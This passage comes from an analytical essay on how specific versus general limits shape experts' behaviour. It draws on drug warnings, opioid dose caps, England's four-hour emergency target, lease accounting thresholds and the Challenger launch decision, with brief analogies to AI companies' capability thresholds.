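Hospital charts show the same neglect, so billing cannot be the whole explanation. Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy (2003), in *A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol*, read the records of every patient on two related diabetes drugs at one veterans' hospital. Troglitazone, the more dangerous of the two, could cause fatal liver damage, so national guidelines called for liver tests. Only 40 percent of troglitazone patients had the test before starting, and 6 percent had all the follow-up tests. For rosiglitazone, the other drug, the figures were 71 and 54 percent.

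Doctors test more when testing is mandatory. Ambrisentan, which treats high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, once had a boxed warning about liver damage, and the FDA required regular liver tests under a formal safety programme. The FDA removed both in March 2011, after new safety data. *Removing the FDA’s Boxed Hepatotoxicity Warning and Liver Function Testing Requirement* reports that testing then fell and use of the drug rose. Neither change occurred with bosentan, which treats the same disease and kept its warning and its tests. After the removal, two thirds of new ambrisentan patients still had a liver test before their first dose, but just over a third had one before their first refill.

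The comparison with bosentan makes it likely that the FDA's decision caused the change. It doesn't show whether doctors stopped testing because it was no longer required or because the new data had persuaded them that the drug was safe for the liver.

Like the warnings that doctors followed least, AI companies' capability thresholds depend on someone running a test. A company that tests late or not at all may never learn that its model has reached the threshold.

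### Cisapride, a precise prohibition that failed

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, mainly in patients who also took medicines that slow its breakdown or who had certain other illnesses. In October 1995 a letter warned American doctors about combining it with certain antibiotics and antifungal drugs. Weatherby (2001), in *Contraindicated medications dispensed with cisapride*, searched the pharmacy claims of a large New England insurer and found that the letter had no discernible effect.

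In June 1998 the FDA expanded the boxed warning, making it much stronger, and the manufacturer, Janssen Pharmaceutica, sent doctors *Important Safety and Efficacy Information* (1998). Much of that document consisted of concrete red lines. It prohibited cisapride for patients taking any of nine named drugs, including the common antibiotics erythromycin and clarithromycin, and for patients with any of the listed conditions, which included kidney failure and congestive heart failure.

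*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before this warning with the year after it at two managed-care organisations and in one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The share of cisapride users who had a condition or took a medicine that the new label ruled out fell from 26, 30 and 60 percent at the three sites to 24, 28 and 58 percent. The improvement was minor even among patients who started the drug after the warning. Smalley and colleagues concluded that the FDA's action had no material effect on prohibited use.

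Weatherby, however, found that after the same warning, pharmacies dispensed cisapride and a prohibited medicine on the same day 66 percent less often. The fall was smaller, though still pronounced, for pairs dispensed within two or four weeks of each other. The two studies counted different things. Smalley and colleagues counted every patient whom the label excluded, including those with heart or kidney disease, while Weatherby counted only pairs of drugs.

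The prohibition therefore seems to have worked best where somebody could easily spot a breach. Most of the prohibited pairs came from a single pharmacy, where a pharmacist or a computer could compare the two prescriptions. But a doctor treating heartburn had to remember the list and check the patient's history to notice heart failure, and nobody else was likely to catch the error. This is an inference from two studies that covered different patients, and neither tested it.

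The 1998 letter was also promoted more widely than its predecessor. It went to more doctors, the media covered it widely, and the large organisations that supply pharmacies with dispensing information were informed. Weatherby thought publicity and direct work with pharmacies might be an important supplement to letters. The 66 percent fall reflects the whole effort, so the study does not show how much the longer and more exact list contributed.

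The letter's text also had faults. Its prohibitions covered nine named drugs but also looser categories, such as "certain antipsychotic medications", and it included three warnings that its lists of drugs were "not comprehensive". A doctor could therefore follow every named prohibition and still not know whether a combination was safe. The letter also covered side effects in infants, confusion, breast enlargement and several other matters, some far less urgent.

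Obeying the warning would also have been disruptive. More than half of the cisapride users at the Medicaid site should not have been taking the drug, so full compliance would have meant finding them another treatment. The Dutch general practitioners in the previous section likewise followed advice less often when it meant changing their routine.

In January 2000 the FDA tightened the limit on cisapride again. Gottlieb (2000) reported in *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort* that doctors were now to reserve the drug for the worst cases in which other treatments had failed, and to record the patient's heart rhythm before prescribing it. The drug left the market soon afterwards. When Health Canada ended Canadian sales, it cited 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythm in the United States, 80 of them fatal. Such cases had continued despite years of letters and label changes telling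 doctors which patients to exclude, and the regulator concluded that doctors could not manage the risk in ordinary use.

### Patients the warning was not meant for

A warning about one group of patients can also reduce treatment in another, which researchers call spillover. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary of Dusetzina's review, gives the example of warnings against antipsychotic drugs for elderly people with dementia. Use often fell sharply in the groups that such warnings named, but it also fell modestly among patients who were not at risk. In Britain, warnings about antidepressants for children and adolescents also reduced prescriptions of fluoxetine, which they had not targeted.

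This is the reverse of the laboratory experiments on dishonesty, where specific rules had no effect on acts they did not name. The people involved had different motives. Someone tempted by a profitable dishonest act looks for a way around the rule, while a doctor worried about harming a patient or being sued may find it easiest to avoid the drug altogether. So people who want to do what a precise limit forbids could read it too narrowly, and people who fear the danger behind it could read the same limit too broadly.

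Such caution can lead to deaths if the drug is useful. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* examined FDA warnings about varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. Use of the drug fell by 38 percent in Medicaid. It also fell in the health system for US military veterans after that system had added its own safety measures, so the study could not separate the effect of those measures from that of the FDA's warnings. The study concluded that the decline may have harmed public health. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* found that use of this asthma drug declined after a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects, although evidence that the drug causes them is lacking.

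Patients who lose one drug often receive another. In the British review by Weatherburn and colleagues, prescriptions of substitute drugs rose by an average of 28 percent after a warning. For the seven health outcomes that Weatherburn and colleagues could estimate, the harms that the warnings were meant to prevent fell by 10 percent, while unintended harms rose by 7 percent. These percentages refer to different illnesses, so subtracting one from the other does not give a net effect, but they are a reason not to treat a fall in prescribing as a success in itself.

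### Letters about a doctor's own patients

Studies of national warnings have no control group, because every doctor receives the warning at about the same time. Two American teams avoided this problem by sending letters to randomly chosen doctors.

One trial concerned quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often prescribe for purposes the FDA has not approved. As much as 75 percent of its use lacks a basis in clinical evidence, according to *The Effect of Informative Letters on the Prescription and Receipt of Seroquel*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. The researchers identified 5,055 primary care practitioners who prescribed far more quetiapine than others in their state. Half received a letter from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, followed by two more with updated figures. The first letter said that their prescribing was extremely high compared with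 their peers' and that they were under review. The other half received letters about an unrelated enrolment rule.

The warning letters reduced the amount of quetiapine each practitioner prescribed by 11.1 percent over nine months and by 15.6 percent after two years. The researchers found no sign that patients died or went to hospital more often, or that practitioners switched patients to other antipsychotics.

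Patients who had been taking quetiapine before the trial received only 3.9 percent less of it over the nine months, counting prescriptions from all their doctors. Perhaps the practitioners mainly started fewer new patients on the drug, or other doctors took over some of the prescribing.

The letters described the recipient's past conduct very precisely but were vague about what to do next. They set no maximum and did not identify the patients who should stop taking the drug. This may well be why use fell even among patients with an approved reason for taking quetiapine, some of whom may have been benefiting, although it fell most among those without one. Government scrutiny was enough to change what practitioners did, but a criterion for choosing patients might have directed the change better.

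An earlier trial by the same team found no effect from letters comparing doctors with their peers. Those letters went only to the top 0.3 percent of prescribers, whereas the later ones reached roughly the top 5 percent and had stronger language about the review. The later letters may have worked better because the most extreme prescribers are unusually hard to influence, or because doctors take little notice of a comparison with no consequences attached.

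In the other trial, the San Diego County medical examiner wrote to clinicians after a patient of theirs died of an overdose, and they cut their opioid prescribing by 9.7 percent compared with colleagues who received no letter. This is probably the closest that prescribing research comes to testing a moral warning on experts at work. The letter influenced clinicians by telling them that their patient had died, without threatening a penalty or setting a maximum dose.

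The letter was still much more specific than a general moral warning. It concerned one identified person and the clinician's own prescribing, and it came with guidance on what to do differently. An appeal to "prescribe responsibly" lets each reader assume it is meant for somebody else, and clinicians had heard about the dangers of opioids for years. The trial had no group that received a general appeal about overdoses, so it cannot show which of the letter's features mattered. It also cannot rule out fear as an explanation, because a letter from a county official about a death may feel like the start of an investigation even if it contains no threat.

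The reductions in the two trials were similar, but the drugs, doctors and comparison groups differ too much to tell whether a threat of review works better than news of a death. Both letters gave doctors information about their own practice that they may not have had, which a national warning cannot do.

### Checklists and the programmes around them

A checklist is more concrete than any letter because it lists each act when it is due, and often a colleague has to confirm that the act was done. The limit is then part of the procedure, so the expert doesn't have to remember it.

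The best-known example comes from intensive-care units in Michigan, where Peter Pronovost and colleagues tried to prevent infections from catheters placed in large veins. Their checklist listed a few familiar precautions, such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin with a particular antiseptic. A nurse could stop the procedure if a doctor skipped one, except in an emergency. Infections fell sharply, but the units also received regular reports of their own infection rates and took part in a wider safety programme, and the study had no control group. The nurse's authority may have mattered more than the list, since most doctors already knew they should wash their hands.

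Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world as part of a project, and reported fewer deaths and complications afterwards. When Ontario's government later pressed all the province's hospitals to use such a checklist, David Urbach and colleagues found little change in either. Perhaps the earlier improvement came mostly from the training and attention that accompanied the list. Many Ontario teams may also have ticked the boxes without carrying out the checks, in which case the Ontario results don't show whether the checks help.

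*Effect of drug utilization reviews on the quality of in-hospital prescribing* tested more directly whether written criteria work on their own. Doctors in Quebec hospitals received explicit criteria for prescribing the drug cisapride. In one hospital they received only the criteria and, later, summaries of how well prescriptions had met them, which had no significant effect. In the other hospitals a pharmacist also contacted the doctor while the patient was still under treatment, and doctors then prescribed cisapride for appropriate reasons more often. But doctors combined cisapride with other drugs less appropriately in all the hospitals, including those where a pharmacist contacted them.

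## Setting a number: compliance, overreaction and gaming

Most of the drug warnings above named a drug or a combination to avoid. Other limits set a number, such as a maximum daily dose or waiting time. Two people can usually agree on whether somebody has passed a number, but the danger rarely begins at exactly that point. Experts in pain medicine, English hospitals and American accounting have all responded strongly to numerical limits, often in ways that the people who set them did not want.

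### Opioid doses: from caution to cap

In March 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published advice for primary care clinicians on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. Opioids differ in strength, so the CDC expressed doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of morphine with roughly the same effect. A milligram of oxycodone counts as 1.5 MME, so a patient who takes 60 milligrams a day is on 90 MME.

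Dowell, Haegerich and Chou (2016), in *CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain*, advised caution at any dose. They recommended that clinicians carefully reassess the benefits and risks before raising a dose to 50 MME a day or more, and avoid raising it to 90 MME or more unless they could carefully justify the decision. The lower figure worked as an alert threshold, which prompts action before the main limit is reached. Both figures applied to decisions to increase a dose, and the recommendations were voluntary.

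Neither number stood out in the evidence. The risk of overdose was 1.9 to 4.6 times as high at 50 to 100 MME as at doses below 20 MME, and 2.0 to 8.9 times as high at 100 MME or more. The experts the CDC consulted agreed that they could not identify a single safe threshold. Among veterans who died of an opioid overdose, the median prescribed dose was 60 MME, so about half had prescriptions well below the 90 MME line.

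Bohnert, Guy and Losby found in *Opioid Prescribing in the United States* that high-dose prescriptions, those of at least 90 MME a day, fell from 683 per 100,000 people in January 2012 to 356 in December 2017. The rate fell by 3.56 a month before the guideline and by 8 a month afterwards. Had the earlier trend continued, the rate would have reached about 430 by the end of 2017, so the guideline probably caused no more than about a quarter of the total fall. The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that first opioid prescriptions among people insured by Blue Cross and Blue Shield had also begun to decline long before even the draft guideline appeared.

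It is less clear that the figure of 90 was responsible. Opioid prescriptions overall fell about 2.4 times as fast after the guideline as before, while high-dose prescriptions fell about 2.2 times as fast. If doctors had been responding mainly to the number, the decline in high-dose prescriptions should have sped up more than the overall decline. *Trends in Opioid Prescribing for Nonspecific Low Back Pain After CDC Guidelines* found that, among opioid prescriptions for back pain, the share above 50 MME a day did not change between 2012 and 2024. Many doctors may have read the guideline as a general warning that opioids were dangerous, much as they read the FDA's warnings.

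Lim, Tope and colleagues (2026) pooled 71 studies from several countries in *The impact of opioid prescribing guidelines on opioid dispensation* and found more evidence of an effect on doses. For patients with chronic pain unrelated to cancer, the yearly trend in dose per person fell by 10.4 percent after a guideline came in (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 19.2 percent), with no clear change in the share of patients who received opioids. But 25 of the 27 guidelines they identified contained a numerical threshold, so their review can hardly show whether including a number makes a guideline work better.

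Insurers and state governments soon turned the advice into firm limits. *Commercial and public payer opioid analgesic prescribing policies* covers eight insurers. A public insurer set a daily limit of 45 MME in the month the guideline appeared, and three commercial insurers set limits of 50 MME over the next two and a half years. The other four had limits of 90 MME or higher by the end of 2018. The paper refers to a federal recommendation of a "daily limit" of 50 MME, although the CDC had only asked clinicians to reassess at that dose.

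The number of states with legal limits on opioid prescribing rose from ten in 2016 to 39 by the end of 2019, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Laws Limiting the Prescribing or Dispensing of Opioids* (2021). Fourteen of them capped the daily dose, at between 30 and 120 MME. Arizona capped initial prescriptions at 90 MME but let doctors go higher after consulting a pain specialist (The DO, 2018). Maine capped doses for new patients at 100 MME and also required doctors to lower the doses of patients already above that level by July 2017, with exemptions for cancer and palliative care (I.M. Matters, 2016). The CDC's figure of 90 MME had never required anyone to lower an existing dose.

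The thresholds also became measures of success for health plans, clinics and individual clinicians, according to *Primary care management of Long-Term opioid therapy*. Bobby Mukkamala, who chaired the board of the American Medical Association, told Route Fifty, in *States Likely to Resist CDC Proposal Easing Opioid Access* (2022), that among states and insurers the old language "became dogma, it became gospel". Lomas had predicted in 1991 that precise recommendations would give insurers criteria for judging doctors. Insurers could enforce the number much more easily than the qualification attached to it, because a computer can instantly compare a prescription with 90 MME but cannot easily tell whether a doctor carefully justified the dose.

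### Harm from lowering the dose

Patients who have taken opioids for years can suffer withdrawal, worse pain and depression when a doctor reduces the dose. Among 113,618 patients on stable doses of at least 50 MME, those whose doctors tapered the dose had 68 percent more overdose events and twice as many mental health crises, according to UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021). Psychiatric News (2021) put the difference at about 3 to 4 events per 100 patients a year. A later paper by members of the same team, *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022), found that the higher risks lasted up to two years after tapering began.

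Doctors may be more likely to taper patients who are already in trouble, which would make tapering look more dangerous than it is. Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this problem in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* by excluding patients with signs of addiction or misuse. They analysed 415,123 episodes of stable treatment and estimated how many patients would overdose, seriously consider suicide or attempt it within about ten months.

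| Starting dose, MME a day | Dose kept stable | Dose tapered | Opioids stopped abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 89 | 0.69% | 0.62% | 0.79% |
| 90 to 199 | 1.02% | 1.23% | 1.65% |
| 200 or more | 1.25% | 1.64% | 1.33% |
| All patients | 0.96% | 1.10% | 1.28% |

Tapering added about 1.5 events per 1,000 patients overall. The study detected no increase below 90 MME but found about 4 more events per 1,000 at 200 MME or more, so the harm was among patients whose doses a cap at 90 would force down. The overall figures for abrupt stopping were worse, but the difference from a stable dose was not statistically significant, and fewer than 2 percent of episodes ended that way.

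Tapering may be safer for patients who have only recently reached a high dose. In *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, patients new to long-term high doses had fewer overdoses if their doctors began tapering within three months. If both studies are right, a dose limit could protect patients who have not yet exceeded it but endanger those who exceeded it long ago.

The guideline and the caps seem to have added little to the existing practice of tapering, at least for the patients in the data that Larochelle and colleagues used. Doctors tapered about 10.6 percent of episodes in 2010 to 2015 and 11.7 percent in 2016 to 2018, while abrupt stopping rose from 1.7 to 1.9 percent. The data cover people with commercial or Medicare Advantage insurance and do not show which patients agreed to a taper, so a minority could still have been seriously harmed.

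Prescribing also fell for patients the guideline had not addressed. Lim and colleagues found declines for people with cancer or acute pain. *Opioid Dispensing Volume and Per-Patient Intensity in Sickle Cell Disease* reports that average daily doses of every opioid it examined fell between March 2016 and December 2020 for patients with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. The CDC had referred doctors to separate guidance for these patients.

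*No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing*, a 2019 paper by Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who also wrote the guideline, objected to hard limits and abrupt tapering. It pointed out that the guideline's sentence about 90 MME did not suggest taking opioids away from anyone already above that dose. It also warned that some clinicians might find it easier to dismiss patients on high doses than to help them taper.

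In 2022, the CDC moved specific doses out of its recommendation statements and into the notes that follow each one, expressly to discourage people from using them as inflexible standards (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain*). It instead told clinicians to avoid raising doses above levels likely to bring diminishing returns. The Association of State and Territorial Health Officials told insurers and medical boards not to tie performance incentives to dose (*Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids*).

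Some states had already begun to loosen their rules. According to the KevinMD opinion article *When state legislators are given the opportunity they vote overwhelmingly* (2025), a 2020 New Hampshire law lets doctors exceed the state's dose limit if they prescribe the lowest amount that controls the pain and see no signs of abuse. But doses for sickle cell patients had not recovered by the end of 2023, a year after the revision. Once insurers and legislatures copy a number into their own rules, whoever set it may struggle to withdraw it.

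### The four-hour target in English hospitals

Unlike the CDC, the English government attached penalties to its number from the start. From 2004 it required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a share it later lowered to 95 percent. Managers whose hospitals did badly risked being fired, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research paper *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*.

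A graph of how long patients stayed shows departures spiking just before 240 minutes and dropping sharply afterwards. Recoveries and the need for a ward bed would not naturally cluster at that moment, so the target must have caused most of the spike.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used such clustering in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* to estimate the target's effect. Their method, called bunching, compares the actual pattern of departures with the smooth curve that departures would probably have followed without a target. If the curve predicts 100 departures in the last ten minutes before the deadline and 300 patients leave, the target has presumably moved about 200 departures into those ten minutes.

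The spike alone cannot show whether patients benefited. Staff could have treated people faster, or they could have admitted patients they would otherwise have kept for more tests, since admission also stopped the clock. They could also have started the clock late or recorded a false time. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood collected evidence of gaming, meaning the practice of meeting the letter of a limit while defeating its purpose. Some ambulances waited outside emergency departments until staff were confident they could deal with the patient in time. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations in the week when the government measured their performance.

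Ambulance services also had a target of reaching life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some altered recorded times to meet it. Bevan and Hood accepted that reported performance had improved a great deal under the targets, but complained that nobody audited the figures well enough to say how much of the improvement was real.

Gruber and colleagues found that the target shortened affected patients' time in the emergency department by 21 minutes and led doctors to treat more intensively and admit more people. Mortality fell by 14 percent. Hospitals would not have achieved this by only falsifying their records, because deaths are harder to fake than departure times.

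The extra admissions might have saved those lives, which would make the benefit a side effect of gaming. But in a column for VoxEU, Gruber and colleagues reported that mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, while larger increases in admissions were not associated with larger falls in mortality. They acknowledged that this part of the analysis does not prove cause and effect. A 14 percent fall in mortality is also surprisingly large when waits fell by an average of only 21 minutes, though waits may have fallen by much more for a few very sick patients. Other research supports the idea that long waits kill. One study estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

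By 2017 the health service as a whole had missed the target for two years. In a debate reported by Medical Xpress (2017), the target's defenders blamed rising demand and full hospitals. They still wanted to keep the target, arguing that it had shortened waits and probably reduced deaths.

The four-hour target did more good than the opioid caps partly because nearly every emergency patient gains from a shorter wait, whereas a lower dose can harm someone who has depended on a higher one for years. The target also allowed exceptions, since doctors could keep 2 percent of patients, and later 5 percent, beyond four hours without the hospital missing the target. A dose cap applies to each patient separately, so a doctor needs an exemption for even one unusual patient.

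### Financial officers and the 90 percent line

American accounting rules long used numbers to decide whether a lease was really a purchase on credit. A company had to show the lease as a debt on its balance sheet, where investors could see it, if, among other tests, the lease ran for at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life or the payments were worth at least 90 percent of its price. For a machine worth 1,000,000 dollars, a company had to show the debt if the lease payments were worth 900,000 dollars, but could keep it off the balance sheet if they were worth 899,000. International rules set out the same tests in words, such as whether the lease covered the "major part" of the asset's life.

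In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011), Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis asked experienced financial officers to classify a lease under either a more precise or a less precise standard. Officers with the more precise standard were more likely to report aggressively by keeping the debt off the balance sheet. A strong audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts, restrained these officers but made little difference to those with the less precise standard.

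A second experiment examined the reason. Officers with the vaguer standard worried more that regulators or courts would second-guess them, so they tried harder to report what the lease really was. A precise standard removes much of that worry, because an officer whose lease comes in at 89.9 percent can show the calculation to anyone who objects.

This seems to contradict the experiments by Mulder and colleagues, in which specific rules produced more ethical decisions than general ones. But their specific rules covered the wrongful act itself, such as a manager taking a supplier's tickets despite a ban on gifts. A financial officer who arranges a lease at 89.9 percent obeys the lease rule completely. When people can adjust the quantity that a rule measures, they also learn from a precise line how far they may go.

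Enforcement matters too. The vaguer accounting standard worked because financial officers feared how a regulator might later interpret it. Mulder and colleagues found that fear of punishment did not explain their results, so the general rules in their experiments probably lacked that deterrent. A vague standard may therefore restrain experts better than a number when a credible outsider will judge them afterwards, but less well when they judge themselves. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, and both the financial officers and the doctors in the vignette studies were deciding hypothetical cases.

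In 2016, the US standard-setter issued rules requiring companies to show nearly all leases longer than a year on their balance sheets, which removed most of the benefit of keeping a lease just under the threshold.

### Why behaviour gathers at the line

A simple calculation explains the clustering. Suppose an expert or an organisation pays a penalty *P* for any result beyond a limit, and that moving a result by one unit costs *c*. If a result would otherwise fall a distance *d* beyond the limit, moving it back pays only when

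*c* × *d* < *P*.

Suppose each breach costs a hospital 100 pounds and each minute saved costs 5 pounds. The hospital gains by hurrying any patient who would otherwise leave less than 20 minutes late. The target gives it no reason to hurry a patient who would leave after six hours, or one who would leave after three. The hospital therefore concentrates on patients who would narrowly miss the target, and departures cluster just before the time limit.

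A larger penalty makes faster treatment worthwhile in more cases, but it also increases the incentive to cheat, because the hospital avoids *P* whether it treats the patient faster or changes the record. If changing the record is easier, a larger penalty may mostly produce false records. Audits help by making falsifying records a worse option for the hospital than treating patients faster.

Overreaction follows from the same calculation when complying mostly hurts somebody else. A doctor who lowers a dose from 120 to 60 MME doesn't feel the patient's pain, but may lose an insurer's approval or a medical licence by staying above the limit. For that doctor *c* is small and *P* is large, so it makes sense to stay well below the limit or refuse such patients. A company that keeps a lease off its books gains from every dollar up to the limit, so it goes as close as it can. People tend to stay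 close to a limit when they profit from the restricted activity and well away from it when they only risk blame.

The calculation also assumes that somebody measures the result. When the people who would be penalised for a breach also control the measurement, they can avoid the penalty by measuring late or not at all. The four-hour clock does not start while a patient waits in an ambulance outside the hospital. A doctor who dismisses a patient on 200 MME no longer has a high dose to report. An AI company has a similar incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if that would oblige it to delay a release. A penalty for crossing a line can therefore make measurement worse unless failing to measure is also penalised, or someone unaffected by the penalty does the measuring.

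## Engineering ethics codes, technical codes and the decision to stop

Engineers work under both general moral warnings and concrete limits. Professional bodies give them ethics codes, which appeal to conscience. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, for example, tells its members to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount". Governments and standards bodies give them technical codes, which set limits on what they build that an inspector can measure, such as how thick a boiler's steel must be for a given pressure.

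The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, from ACM and IEEE-CS, the two main societies for computing professionals, has a short version that states aspirations and a full version that adds details and examples. Its preamble warns that aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty", and that details without aspirations can become legalistic.

### What an ethics code does to decisions

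In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a different ACM code, the society's general code of ethics, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version, with the full text one click away. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 situations, many based on dilemmas programmers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

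The ACM's code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran software that cut their emissions only during inspections. By the paper's counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that it was still admirable for the ACM to keep a robust code, but that the profession now had to ask what would promote ethical behaviour.

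The experiment compared one general appeal with another, because the control group had also read that their employer valued ethics. It is therefore weak evidence on whether a code works better than no mention of ethics. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 25 to 30 percentage points in any one situation. It also measured intentions rather than behaviour. McNamara and colleagues cite eight earlier studies of simulated decisions in other fields, six of which found fewer unethical choices when people had a code.

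None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Remembering a particular case and its consequences may influence a programmer more than a page of principles, though students who follow the news may also differ from the others in other ways.

Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. After they accounted for an organisation's wider ethical climate, having a code of conduct had no detectable effect, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. Several factors also predicted people's behaviour better than their intentions, which offers some reassurance that the field's findings do not all depend on hypothetical answers. However, *Good apples in good barrels*, a later paper on code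 enforcement, notes that the enforcement finding rests on few studies. Companies that enforce their codes probably also differ from others in hiring and pay.

Professional bodies enforce ethics codes after someone has breached them, but an engineer who thinks tomorrow's launch will kill people needs something that works before the launch.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where rubber O-rings failed to hold back hot gas. Cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape. In tests in 1985, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap beside it widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had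 not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, learned that the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). They presented their data to NASA in a telephone conference that evening, and Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, gave their advice not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C). That was the O-ring temperature on the coldest earlier launch, a year before, when hot gas had blown past a seal and left soot that one engineer described as "jet black". The advice set a measurable limit and specified what to do below it. Joe Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

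Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, objected. NASA used a written list of launch commit criteria to decide whether a shuttle could fly, and the list included no temperature limit for the joints. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the advice was an attempt to "generate a new Launch Commit Criteria on the eve of launch" after 24 successful flights. He argued that with a 53°F limit, NASA might be unable to launch until April. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

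Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer, but Thiokol's staff talked among themselves for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay, one with a sketch of the joint and the other with photographs of the soot. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then said that they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching.

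Lund later said he changed his mind because what Thiokol had to prove had changed. In earlier reviews, the company had defended its view that the boosters were ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could prove absolutely that the motor would fail.

A second contractor, Rockwell, gave a vaguer warning that was easier to disregard. Its engineers worried that ice on the launch tower might damage the orbiter, which Rockwell had built, and their president in California thought a launch unsafe. At the meeting on launch morning, a Rockwell vice-president said that the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. NASA's managers did not take this as a recommendation to stop, and the Commission agreed that it was ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident. NASA's managers could launch without overruling Rockwell, whereas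 NASA and Thiokol argued for more than two hours before setting aside Thiokol's figure of 53°F.

### What a written temperature limit might have changed

Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the Commission that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if that figure had been in the criteria. He was speaking after the accident, when few officials would have said anything else, so his testimony is weaker evidence than what people did on the night.

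At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, to report that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters and that parachutes might be damaged. Mulloy had to raise this because the launch criteria covered weather in the recovery area, although that criterion was only advisory. Mulloy did not mention the argument over the O-rings, whose failure could kill the crew, because no criterion covered joint temperature and Mulloy regarded the matter as settled at a lower level. The next morning an inspection team measured about 8°F on part of the right booster and did not report it, because no criterion covered surface temperature.

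A written limit would therefore very likely have brought the dispute to Aldrich and his superiors. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

NASA's other limits did not stop the launch. Aldrich went ahead after hearing that the recovery weather was outside its limits. During Thiokol's private discussion, Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, argued that the motor was qualified only between 40 and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this reading absurd, since so much propellant would barely cool even after several hours in air at 100 below zero. NASA thus already had a precise limit that might have stopped the launch, but Mulloy read it as applying to a temperature that the cold hardly changed.

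In July 1985, after finding that one O-ring had failed to seal and its backup had begun to erode, Mulloy had also placed a formal "launch constraint" on the shuttle. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. NASA's rules required that senior managers be told about the constraint, but the Commission found no mention of it in any flight review briefing. Mulloy would probably have waived a temperature limit too, if he alone could waive it.

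Thiokol's number was also hard to defend. It was the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, but nobody had shown that the seals began to fail at that temperature, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked. Someone on the call also pointed out that gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

Better evidence was already in NASA's records. The managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53 and 75°F. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

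C(7, 4) / C(24, 4) = 35 / 10,626,

or about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the case, because the Commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results. Still, an engineer who had done this sum in the autumn of 1985 could have proposed a limit of about 65°F with data behind it and months to argue for it.

### How damage became acceptable

The Rogers Commission blamed the decision to launch Challenger partly on people who set safety limits aside. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, and that NASA had waived launch constraints at the expense of safety.

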